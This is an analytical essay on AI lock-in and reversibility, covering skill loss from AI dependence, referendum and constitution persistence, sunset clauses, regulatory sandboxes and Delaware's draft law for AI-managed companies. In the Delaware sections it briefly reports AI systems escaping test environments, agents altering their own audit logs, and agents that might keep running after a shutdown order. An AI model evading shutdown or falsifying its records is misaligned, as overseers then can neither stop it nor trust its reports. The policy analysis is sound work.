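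In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but its engineering arguments can't be checked against observations because the systems they describe do not exist.

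An institution might become permanent without anyone making a single irreversible decision that others could oppose. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a government could first secure a few decades of stability, then extend it to centuries as its technology improved.

### Losing the ability to do without AI

Dependence can make a much weaker system hard to remove. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several measurements of skill loss. After 12 weeks of using AI in colonoscopies, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths at a 21% lower rate when they worked without it. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group in exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss.

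The rest of their paper is modelling. Let H be human skill and D the share of work that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already have some skill. The second represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, fixed at 0.01, lets people relearn after losing all their skill. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

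In the simulations, people's skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's ability is below 0.80 of an expert's. Their skill falls to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline.

The evidence for this cliff is thin. Park and colleagues fit the forgetting rate in each profession to a single observation, which any curve with one adjustable constant could match. They also fit the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but they used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, so the fit provides little evidence about AI. None of their data shows a population crossing the threshold.

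Their claim that lost skill is almost irrecoverable also needs qualifying. They estimate that recovering from zero takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α. But the first equation implies that if people stopped delegating completely, skill would climb from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α. If α is 0.5 a year, for example, recovery takes about nine years instead of 200. In the model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating as long as the AI is better than they are. A government could in principle require people to practice, but nine years is longer than most governments last, and the service would be worse in the meantime.

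The bodies that would order a change also need skilled staff. Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them. Such a shortage makes institutions harder to undo even if the law stays the same.

### How long ordinary policies last

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has measured how long policies last after a vote. He studied more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He used close votes because popular laws both pass more easily and last longer, which would distort a simple count of surviving laws. Whether a measure gets 49.9% or 50.1% is mostly luck, so the measures that barely failed show what would have happened if those that barely passed had failed. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

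Narrowly passing a referendum, rather than narrowly failing, raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by about 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few decades, but after that the gap narrowed only slowly.

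In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same method on votes to preserve land. They found that towns where a measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums. Campaigners do try again, but in Freitas-Groff's data they often give up before they win.

He argues that policies last because people stop paying attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal whether or not it passed. He found no evidence that policies generally changed people's minds or created their own support, so a law can last without defenders. This is consistent with Pierson's argument, because the average ballot measure creates no group as large or as easy to mobilise as pensioners. Policies that affected more people or had more news coverage did not last as long, while those with larger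 budgets or greater apparent importance lasted about as long as the rest.

The study measures only whether a policy stayed on the books, not what it achieved or how hard it would have been to repeal, so it cannot distinguish laws that nobody tried to repeal from laws that nobody could. It compares close votes, and in a simulation the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because these would more often have passed later if they had first failed. Taxes and other policies that legislators can adjust by degrees were also less persistent, since a failed proposal often returned in a weaker form. Smaller samples of ordinary legislation and of referendums abroad gave similar results, but there are too few cases on any one subject to tell whether technology laws behave differently.

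The results are also evidence against assuming that a rejected measure can easily be adopted later. A measure that narrowly fails may remain unenacted for a century, even if voters later come to want it.

### Why constitutions die younger

Constitutions, though meant to last, are much more fragile. Elkins and colleagues counted 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. The abstract of a version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years. According to their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last longer than 19 years, the lifespan Jefferson recommended.

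A constitution's yearly risk of ending peaks at age 15, at about 27 in 1,000, and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50, according to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). The pattern of rising and then falling risk is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because if the risk never exceeded 27 in 1,000, at least 59% of constitutions would last 19 years, not the estimated half.

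In Elkins and colleagues' theory, the main threat to a constitution is a president or prime minister who wants more power than it allows. Wars and other crises make breaking the rules more tempting. Such a leader may hold back if others will enforce the limits, and may amend the constitution instead of discarding it if amendment is easy. Elkins and colleagues find that broad participation in adopting a constitution, a workable amendment procedure, and detailed provisions help it survive and can add decades to its life.

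Norway's constitution of 1814 has survived through change. The Local reports that Norwegians have amended it 316 times, in 67 years. The US Constitution has lasted even though a small group wrote it, it contains little detail, and it is very hard to amend, which makes it an exception to the theory that these features make a constitution less likely to last.

Part of the contrast between constitutions and ordinary policies comes from how each study defines survival. Freitas-Groff treated a policy as surviving if some version of it remained in force. Elkins and colleagues treated a constitution as ended whenever a country replaced it without following its amendment procedure, even if much of the text survived. Across 92 features, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions by the time of their study, but its government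 had remained authoritarian throughout. The samples also differ in that American states have had far fewer coups and invasions than the world as a whole.

Most policies survive because powerful people forget about them, but a ruler will always remember a constitution that limits his time in office. Most ordinary laws also outlive a change of constitution, since a new government still needs rules on property and contracts.

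These findings suggest that different AI laws carry different risks. A technical statute on company registration may persist because few people ever look at it again. A regime that restrains the most powerful governments and developers is more like a constitution, and its supporters should worry at least as much about early collapse as about permanence.

### A checklist for estimating reversal cost

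None of these studies estimates how hard it would be to undo a particular institution. An estimate has to be based on the details of the proposal, and the following questions cover the main factors.

1. What earlier state would reversal restore, and which losses could nothing restore? Deaths and published model weights belong in a separate account from money.
2. Who will gain from the arrangement, and how soon could they organise? Estimate their numbers after one, five and twenty years.
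3. What will people build, buy or sign in the belief that the arrangement will last? Include debts, long contracts, software and professional training.
4. Whose agreement would repeal need? List every body that could block or delay it, including courts that might treat a company's charter as a protected contract.
5. Where could the affected people or companies go, how much would moving cost them, and would they return if the rules changed back?
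6. Does the alternative still work? The best evidence is a rehearsal, such as running a public service for a week without its AI system.
7. Could the people who operate the institution refuse to continue? If software operates it, find out who can switch the software off and whether anyone has tested the switch.
8. Would evidence of failure lead to correction? Besides the authority to act and a workable alternative, Tran lists three conditions: institutions must recognise and retain what they learn, pass it on to one another, and protect people who challenge a decision.
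9. How much harm will build up before reversal is complete? Count the time needed to notice the problem, to decide, and to wind the arrangement down.

Delay alone can use up most of the legislature's limit of 25. Suppose a failed legal form does harm worth a constant 4 a year, and officials need two years to notice the failure, one to repeal the law and two to close the companies. The harm over those five years totals 20, so the repealable law is better than waiting only if compensation, legal disputes and everything else add less than 5.

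Giving c as a range, with a separate figure for each possible repeal date, is more honest. The same questions apply to a decision not to act. If a legislature rejects a licensing system for AI developers, for example, it should estimate what introducing one would cost five years later, when more companies have built their businesses without it and the people who would have staffed the agency have found other work.

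## Laws that expire, pilots and review clauses

If policies last because people stop paying attention to them, as Freitas-Groff argues, a legislature can plan a review of a law when passing it, and limit how much people come to rely on the law before then. Such precautions date back at least to the 1770s, by which time most American colonial legislatures had committees that reported on which temporary laws needed renewing, according to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007).

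### What each device changes

A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while a permanent law continues until the legislature repeals it. Gersen finds no other formal difference between them, but this one matters because passing any law is difficult. In 1789 Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, wanted an expiry date in a tax law because otherwise the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. But an expiry date lets opponents block renewal instead, as Madison warned Jefferson.

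The legislature's example shows when this is an improvement. Suppose undoing the new legal form, by repeal or expiry, loses 10, and deadlock prevents the legislature from acting half the time. Deadlock under an ordinary law keeps a failed form in place, which loses 120 instead of 10. If the law has a sunset clause, deadlock lets a successful form expire, which gives up the gain of 100 and loses 10 in winding it up. Either mistake leaves the legislature 110 worse off, so the better default depends on whether success or failure is more likely. With a 60% chance of success, the ordinary law is worth 44 and the law with a sunset clause 33.

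In practice, people who profit from a successful form will press for its renewal. If the legislature renewed successful forms 90% of the time and let every failed one expire, the law with a sunset clause would be worth about 59. But people who profit from a failed form may get it renewed too. If the legislature renewed more than about 35% of failed forms, the ordinary law would again be better.

Expiry may be the wrong default for a law that prevents rare disasters. Keeping an unnecessary safety rule for a few more years is usually a much smaller mistake than losing a necessary one because two parties could not agree to renew it.

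A review clause requires somebody to examine a law but leaves it in force if they do nothing more. Since 1998, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission has had to check every two years whether competition has made its rules for telecommunications companies unnecessary. Texas combines review with expiry. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), each state agency first evaluates itself. The staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then analyse the agency's performance and costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings.

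A pilot limits how many people and assets depend on a rule while officials learn about it. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) distinguishes experimental laws, which test a rule on a limited group, from sunset clauses, which can apply to everyone. Keeping the group small makes the rule easier to undo but problems harder to detect. If each company in a trial has an independent 10% chance of a serious failure, a trial of 10 companies has a 35% chance of showing none, and a trial of 50 has about a 0.5% chance. But if the risk is 1% per company, even a trial of 50 will show no failures about 61% of the time.

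Unlike a sunset clause in the law under which a company was formed, a finite-life charter ends the company itself on a set date. Delaware corporations exist perpetually unless their charters set a limit. Schwartz's *Finite Ventures* describes businesses that choose one. Private equity and venture capital funds usually last ten years, and insurance syndicates at Lloyd's of London last three. Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which raise money to buy another business, last about two.

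Schwartz argues that a fund's end date disciplines its managers because investors will judge their results when the fund closes, and managers with poor results will struggle to raise another one. An AI manager has no career to protect, although the firm that supplies it may have a reputation.

A limited life suits a company whose purpose or main asset is temporary, such as one that exists to exploit a patent. But investors can't commit their money for longer than the company's life, and managers may behave worse as the end approaches. The founders of a SPAC, for instance, usually profit only if it buys a company, so near the deadline they may prefer a bad purchase to none.

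### How often temporary laws end

Some well-known temporary laws in the United States have ended, but Congress has kept most of the content of others.

| Law | First expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Independent counsel law, 1978 | 1983 | Renewed it twice, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it end in 1999 |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | 2004 | Let it end |
| Tax cuts, 2001 | 2010 | Extended them for two years, then made about four-fifths of them permanent by value |
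| Patriot Act, 2001 (16 surveillance provisions) | 2005 | Made 14 permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two until 2020 |
| Terrorism insurance programme, 2002 | 2005 | Extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019 |
| Income tax cuts for individuals, 2017 | 2025 | Made most of them permanent in 2025 |

The terrorism insurance programme shows how a temporary problem can produce a lasting law. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it, and Congress agreed to share their losses for three years. Gersen notes that private insurers had begun to return to the market by the time the law passed. Congress has nevertheless extended the programme four times.

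*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the vote on renewal and suggests why some temporary laws are renewed and others lapse. It concludes that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return, not on the temporary policy itself. When a broad tax cut expires, most people's taxes rise, which few legislators will accept. By contrast, when the independent counsel law expired, the Justice Department could still appoint outside prosecutors under its own rules.

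Both parties were willing to let the independent counsel law expire in 1999. Congress had created independent counsels after the Watergate scandal to investigate senior officials, and they had since investigated both Republican and Democratic administrations. Even Kenneth Starr, who had used the law to investigate President Clinton, told a Senate committee that Congress should not renew it.

The effect of a sunset clause in a law on AI companies would depend heavily on the legal situation after the law expired. If expiry left thousands of companies without clear legal status, legislators would probably renew even a bad law.

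New evidence can also change the result. The government used a temporary provision of the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the provision several times before Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed this use to the public in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. When the provision next came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave critics an opportunity, but the evidence came from a leak rather than the law's own procedures.

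We can't tell from these cases how often temporary laws end, because people remember the controversial ones. Gersen knew of no comprehensive study in 2007 and concluded from scattered examples that neither renewal nor expiry was the norm. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring, but let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, since legislators choose which laws to make temporary and may expect from the start to renew them.

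The first American state law requiring regular sunset reviews of agencies dates from 1976, and half the states eventually followed. The reviews were expensive, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, complained that they had abolished only trivial regulations. Even so, 33 states, including Delaware, had some form of sunset review in 2010, according to the Mercatus Center. Florida repealed its version the next year.

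Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, test whether sunset laws improve state government. They use data from 1963 to 2022 and distinguish end dates for agencies, end dates for rules, and reviews led by the executive (Cicero Institute, *New Research*). In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports that end dates for agencies brought the most consistent gains, though these varied widely between states. End dates for rules helped only where legislators seriously reviewed the rules and a rule expired unless they acted. He concludes that end dates become symbolic without a credible threat of expiry. Quandt directs research at the Cicero Institute, a policy group, so a replication by researchers elsewhere would be valuable.

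### Lobbying, planning and compromise

The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argues in *Lasting legislation* (2011) that temporary laws do more harm than good. She says they damage the political process, because each expiry date gives interest groups another reason to lobby and legislators another chance to seek their money, and that people can't plan when they don't know which law will apply next year. She also disputes the benefits that supporters claim, such as better information and more flexibility for lawmakers.

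Deadlines can also give politicians leverage over unrelated questions. In 2017 the board that licenses doctors in Texas was due to expire. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up its renewal to force a special session on other bills, including one about which public toilets transgender people could use. This worked because letting the state stop licensing doctors was not a serious option.

Supporters of temporary tax laws claim that expiry makes Congress face the laws' full cost, because official estimates for a permanent law cover only a limited number of years, while every renewal needs a new estimate. The 2017 tax cuts are evidence against this claim. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, report that expiry dates reduced the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said at the time that the dates hid the true cost because Congress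 would probably extend the cuts, which it later did.

Gersen answers the objection about lobbying by pointing out that permanent laws attract lobbyists too. Opponents can seek to repeal a permanent law in any year, so its supporters must always be ready to defend it. Opponents of a law that will expire in three years have little reason to attack it before then, and its supporters should spend less on lobbying for a benefit that may not last. Expiry may therefore change when people lobby without increasing the total. Lobbyists who must return for renewal also have more reason to tell the truth, since legislators can punish them for earlier lies.

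The objection about planning is harder to answer, because uncertainty is part of how an expiry date works. People who doubt that a law will last make fewer investments that depend on it, which keeps the law easier to reverse. But they may also invest so little that nothing can be learned from the trial. Gersen warns that temporary laws can distort an experiment in either direction. If a law offers a benefit, people may rush to collect it before it ends, making the policy look more effective than it is. If it requires expensive changes, they may wait for it to expire, making it look less effective. A three-year law on AI companies might attract mainly owners who could make money within three years, and lawmakers would learn little about the rest.

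A later expiry date reduces this distortion but gives people time to become dependent on the law. Gersen expects people to treat a ten-year law as if it were permanent for much of that time. In the earlier example, where the cost of reversal rises, a first expiry date after year five would come too late.

The strength of Kysar's case depends on what the law is about. Gersen distinguishes questions that have a correct answer, given the facts, from questions on which people want different things. Much tax policy involves conflicting preferences, so legislators may repeat the same argument at every deadline. But whether an AI agent can reliably keep a company's accounts is a factual question, and a later legislature could know more about it.

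Some people also value sunset clauses as a way to reach compromises, because they give a law's opponents a second chance to stop it. Underhill and Ayres tested this by asking 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public insurance. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had either no sunset clause, a standard one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Sunset clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. They also made liberals more confident that a future Congress would change a conservative law if it failed. That confidence looks optimistic, at least for tax cuts, given the renewals of 2013 and 2025.

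### What sandboxes teach, and to whom

In November 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, created the first regulatory sandbox. The sandbox admits new financial technology firms in groups and lets them test products on a limited number of customers for six months. A case officer advises each firm and helps design its test. About 50 countries had copied the idea by 2020.

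Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, studied the 118 firms in the first five groups. The groups entered at different times, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. Entry increased the capital a firm raised over the next two years by about 15%, or $700,000 on average. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that entry improved firms' chances of survival and increased their patenting.

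These are benefits to participants. Cornelli and colleagues say one purpose of a sandbox is to help regulators learn, but they don't measure whether it does. They also say too little time had passed to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. To find out whether the regulator learned anything, researchers would need to count the risks it discovered before a product reached the wider market, the rules it changed as a result, and the firms it stopped.

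The timing of the investment suggests that investors learned little from the tests either. The effect of entry on investment was strongest in the first two quarters, while most firms were still testing, and was small and statistically insignificant by the fourth. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. Entry helped less when a firm's chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the case officers' advice was valuable.

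These benefits can reduce a sandbox's option value, because better-funded firms can serve more customers and spend more on lobbying, which can make the policy being tested harder to end. Higher survival among firms is also ambiguous evidence of success, since a sandbox that exposed bad products early might cause more firms to close.

A sandbox can collect the kind of evidence officials need. In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system made by Doctronic renew some prescriptions. Doctors had to review its first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before it could act without them. If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, officials could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1.2%. They would still know little about rarer mistakes, or about how patients behave once no doctor is involved.

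### Making sure that somebody can stop

In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argue that investing in stages does not give a company an option unless it would really abandon the project. Tewari summarises the conditions for a real option as a credible right, a limited loss and a meaningful decision later. Financial options meet them easily, because the share price is public and the option lapses on a fixed date. They are harder for a project inside a company to meet. If a new material fails in its intended market, its supporters can suggest another, and nobody can prove that every possible market will fail.

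Supporters of a public pilot can change the goal in the same way. A state might start a trial of AI-managed companies to test whether they pay their debts, then keep the companies because they bring in registration fees. To prevent this, the legislature can write down in advance what would count as failure, such as more than one company in 20 leaving an injured person unpaid. A fixed test will sometimes end a project that would have led to a valuable unexpected use. But the legislature can start a new trial with a new goal, which supporters would then have to argue for openly.

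The evidence must also reach legislators before the deadline, and Delaware's draft does not guarantee this. If an independent evaluation takes six months and hearings and drafting take another six, legislators deciding whether to renew a three-year law will have at most two years of evidence. Somebody other than the programme's managers should do the evaluation. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) suggests a similar role for federal inspectors general, who audit government agencies from within. They would regularly check whether the costs and benefits of major regulations matched the predictions, beginning with a pilot study of the reviews.

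Even with good evidence, legislators will hesitate to let a law expire if it would cause chaos. Finite-life charters can help. If every company in a trial has a charter that ends soon after the trial does, owners and customers know the end date before they sign contracts, and expiry leaves no companies behind. Legislators can then base renewal on whether the law worked, without having to keep it to avoid stranding thousands of people.

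*After the sunset* (2013) argues that a temporary law can influence people even after it expires. The independent counsel law, for example, let counsels already at work finish their investigations, and one did not close his office until 2006.

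## Creating a new legal form for companies run by AI

American law once treated a company's charter as a promise that the state could not take back. George III's 1769 charter for Dartmouth College in New Hampshire let twelve trustees run the college and choose their own successors. In 1816 the state legislature enlarged the board to 21, added 25 overseers and turned the college into a university. The old trustees sued William Woodward, who held the college's records and seal, and won in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract, which the US Constitution forbids states to impair.

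Justice Joseph Story agreed, but wrote in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the power to change a charter when granting it. Many states began doing so. Delaware's 1831 constitution required the legislature to reserve the power to revoke new charters, and most of those charters lapsed after 20 years unless the legislature re-enacted them. Delaware later dropped the time limit but kept the power to amend or repeal its company laws.

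Story's remedy lets a state change the rule, but not undo everything people have done under it. In 1872 Massachusetts used a reserved power to repeal the charter of a freight railway in Boston. The Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Greenwood v. Freight Company*, and the company lost its right to exist. But its property and contracts survived, for the benefit of its shareholders and creditors.

Section 81-901 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill on artificial intelligence companies (AICs) applies Story's remedy by reserving the power to amend or repeal the chapter that creates AICs. The chapter that sets up the trial has no such clause, so a company approved for a 24-month test might argue that the state had promised it the full period. It would probably lose, because courts have read state grants narrowly since *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), but adding one sentence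 to the bill would remove the doubt.

### The manager, the owner and the money

An AI agent manages an AIC, and a single owner, called the member, provides its capital. The member may be a person or a Delaware business, but only businesses can apply to join the trial. The people behind an AIC would therefore usually have two layers of limited liability, their own company's and the AIC's.

If the AIC loses its agent, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. This makes switching off an agent less disruptive, provided the member still employs people who know how to do the work.

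The AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set. A member who keeps the company adequately funded is generally not liable for what it does. The exceptions cover fraud, willful violations of law, and business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

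The draft does not make clear how much protection this gives. Suppose an AIC has assets of $1 million and a required minimum of $500,000, and it causes injuries worth $10 million, which leaves it underfunded. One provision obliges the member to contribute whatever is necessary to keep the company adequately capitalized, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, it would make the member pay in more than $9.5 million. But another provision protects the member from the company's debts, whether "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and therefore who pays for a failed trial. The injured people can recover in full from a solvent owner if the duty to contribute prevails, but otherwise they share $1 million.

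### Running the trial and stopping it

A committee with ten voting members would decide who joins. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two of the others. The committee could exempt an applicant from state rules, but only if the agency responsible for each rule agreed.

As written, the draft lets an AIC in the trial test its business only with other organisations, because its definition of the permitted "counterparties" leaves out individuals. A shop like Luna's in San Francisco, which sells to passers-by, could not take part. This restriction protects consumers, but it also means that legislators would learn little about how AI managers treat them, even though a permanent law might let AICs sell to anyone.

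The Secretary of State may suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the law or is about to. Harm to the interests of Delaware or its residents is also enough. The participant can appeal to the committee but not to a court under the state's administrative procedures. These broad powers make the trial easier to stop than most business activity, if officials are willing to use them.

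They also need the agent to stop when its owner tells it to. The draft requires applicants to swear that they can terminate the agent, but not to demonstrate it. In 2026 AI developers disclosed dozens of incidents in which their systems misbehaved, including escapes from closed test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told WHYY that those environments were technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware proposes a legal one. But the legal sandbox relies on technical control, since an order to shut down an agent achieves nothing if the agent keeps running. Executives of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, acknowledged in a background paper that agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable".

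Officials would also depend on the agent for evidence, because it must record its own actions. Fasken mentions reports of agents altering records and audit logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence. State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, says an attorney would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The June draft does not require this, so the requirement may be in a later version or in rules the committee has yet to write.

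### What Delaware could take back

Repealing the act would undo some of the trial's effects more completely than others.

| Effect | How to undo it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| The new legal form | Repeal or expiry | Companies formed under it |
| The agent's control of a company | Suspension or shutdown | Contracts the agent has made |
| Continuing duties to customers | The owner performs them or finds someone else who will | Customers without service if the owner is insolvent |
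| Losses to outsiders | Compensation, where money can make up for the loss | Deaths, and losses beyond what the company and its owner can pay |
| Agreements with other regulators | Withdrawal | AICs already operating elsewhere |
| Laws copied by other states | Each state must repeal its own | Companies formed under those laws |

The act's influence as a precedent is harder to assess, because judges and legislators elsewhere could adopt its ideas even after Delaware had abandoned them. For example, the draft defines "person" to include an AI agent acting as manager, and it presumes that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

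States have copied a new type of company before. They were slow to adopt Wyoming's limited liability company (LLC), but by 1996 every state had a similar law. An AIC might not need other states to copy the law that creates it. American states usually apply the law of a company's home state when deciding whether its owners are liable, so an AIC formed in Delaware could keep its liability shield in other states. The draft also allows the committee to make agreements with other states and countries so that AICs can operate there.

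No AIC exists yet, but there is already a lobby for them. Norm Ai, which would benefit if AI agents ran more companies, was paid $10,000 by Delaware for consulting in September, Delaware Public Media reports. The state also stands to gain, because taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Each AIC would owe $1,000 a year in tax, so 20,000 of them would add 1% to the $2 billion. A small trial would therefore raise almost nothing, though a permanent form could raise a lot if it became popular.

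Patibanda-Sanchez also said that if the agents prove beneficial and responsible, officials want to move the AIC law "out of the sandbox" and into the state's ordinary laws. That is a reasonable aim for a trial, but Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee that judges the results. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* raises the similar concern that the official who would run the plan co-wrote its public announcement with the founder of the firm building it.

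The voting rules, by contrast, would probably make the act easier to end than to pass. The bill needs three-fifths of each chamber because it imposes a tax and fees, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. Repeal imposes no tax, so a simple majority would presumably be enough. An extension would probably also need three-fifths because it would prolong the tax, in which case 17 representatives could block it and let the act expire.

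### A report that comes too late

The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test, so it may come after the act has expired. The possible delay depends on when the state starts the 30-month programme.

| Months after enactment | If the state starts at once | If it takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| Trial programme ends | 30 | 36 |
| Latest date for the final report | 36 | 42 |
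| Act expires | 36 | 36 |

Even on the fastest schedule, the final report could arrive on the day the act expires. On the slower schedule, the committee and its duty to report might no longer exist when the report is due, because the expiring act creates both. The draft allows interim reports but doesn't require them.

This conflicts with *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), in which the supporters promise legislators "a full record" for deciding what to do next. For the final report to reach legislators six months before expiry, the last test would have to end by month 24. A company that joined in month 6 would then have 18 months instead of 24. The committee could arrange this itself, because the draft lets it close applications early and attach conditions to approvals.

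Legislators would also struggle to check the report, because the draft exempts participants' records from public disclosure. The four nonvoting legislators on the committee could see the records but would have to keep them confidential, so their colleagues would mostly have to rely on the committee's summary.

### Who answers for an agent

John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not governments approve. They expect that, without a carefully designed legal form in the United States, this activity will "migrate offshore" and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

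The legal scholar Kevin Werbach makes a broader version of their other argument, that a legal entity gives injured people somebody to sue. In *Agents, Inc*, he contends that tort, contract and agency law cannot close the accountability gap on their own. Courts need to know who is responsible and what caused the harm, and there must be money to pay for it.

Migration would be a loss from delay, but this argument against delay is weakest for the agents that most need control. People who want to avoid courts would not apply to a programme that requires capital, audits and disclosure. If a reputable company uses an agent to sign its contracts, the company is usually liable for them, so moving that agent into an AIC might leave the injured person with a defendant that has less money.

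David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is referring to this second case when he warns of "outsourcing liability". He called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Christopher Bruner sees no overall plan for dealing with the damage that AI-run companies could do, and doubts that pressing ahead makes sense. Andrew Baker of the University of California thinks the idea may be an attempt to give legal certainty to businesses that use agents, but expects an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield will encourage people to use riskier models.

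Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the purpose is to shield anyone, and says the state wants to define exactly where liability falls. The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join is the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an AIC makes it clearer whom to sue while limiting how much the owner can lose.

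Fasken adds that the prospect of paying damages is only one restraint on human managers. They can also lose their jobs and reputations or go to prison, and most have a conscience. More capital in the company would help compensate victims but would not replace the other restraints.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026. Comer feared that Delaware's proposal would protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use a state's rules to keep out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he requested documents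 going back to January 2025, with a deadline of 9 November. Meyer said he would wait for the politics to calm down after the election.

Comer will lose his chairmanship because Democrats won the House, but the pressure may not ease. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Congress could also reverse Delaware's choice without its consent. Burns thinks a federal takeover of corporate law could destroy Delaware's entire business of registering companies, so a badly received experiment might risk far more revenue than AICs would bring in.

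At the end of October, the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. The draft names the 153rd General Assembly, whose session ended on 1 July 2026 according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). Its sponsors will have to wait until the next General Assembly meets in January 2027 to introduce it.

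### Companies without members

AI agents may already be able to run companies under existing law. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a method that uses an ordinary LLC:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person leaves, and the software's decisions continue to bind the company.

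LLC laws generally dissolve a company that goes without members for a certain time, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule in some states. Where it can't, two companies might each become the other's only member. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, replied that courts should not read statutes in a way their legislators never intended. The method's legal validity remains uncertain. A person can use a milder version with less risk by remaining the member and following the software's advice.

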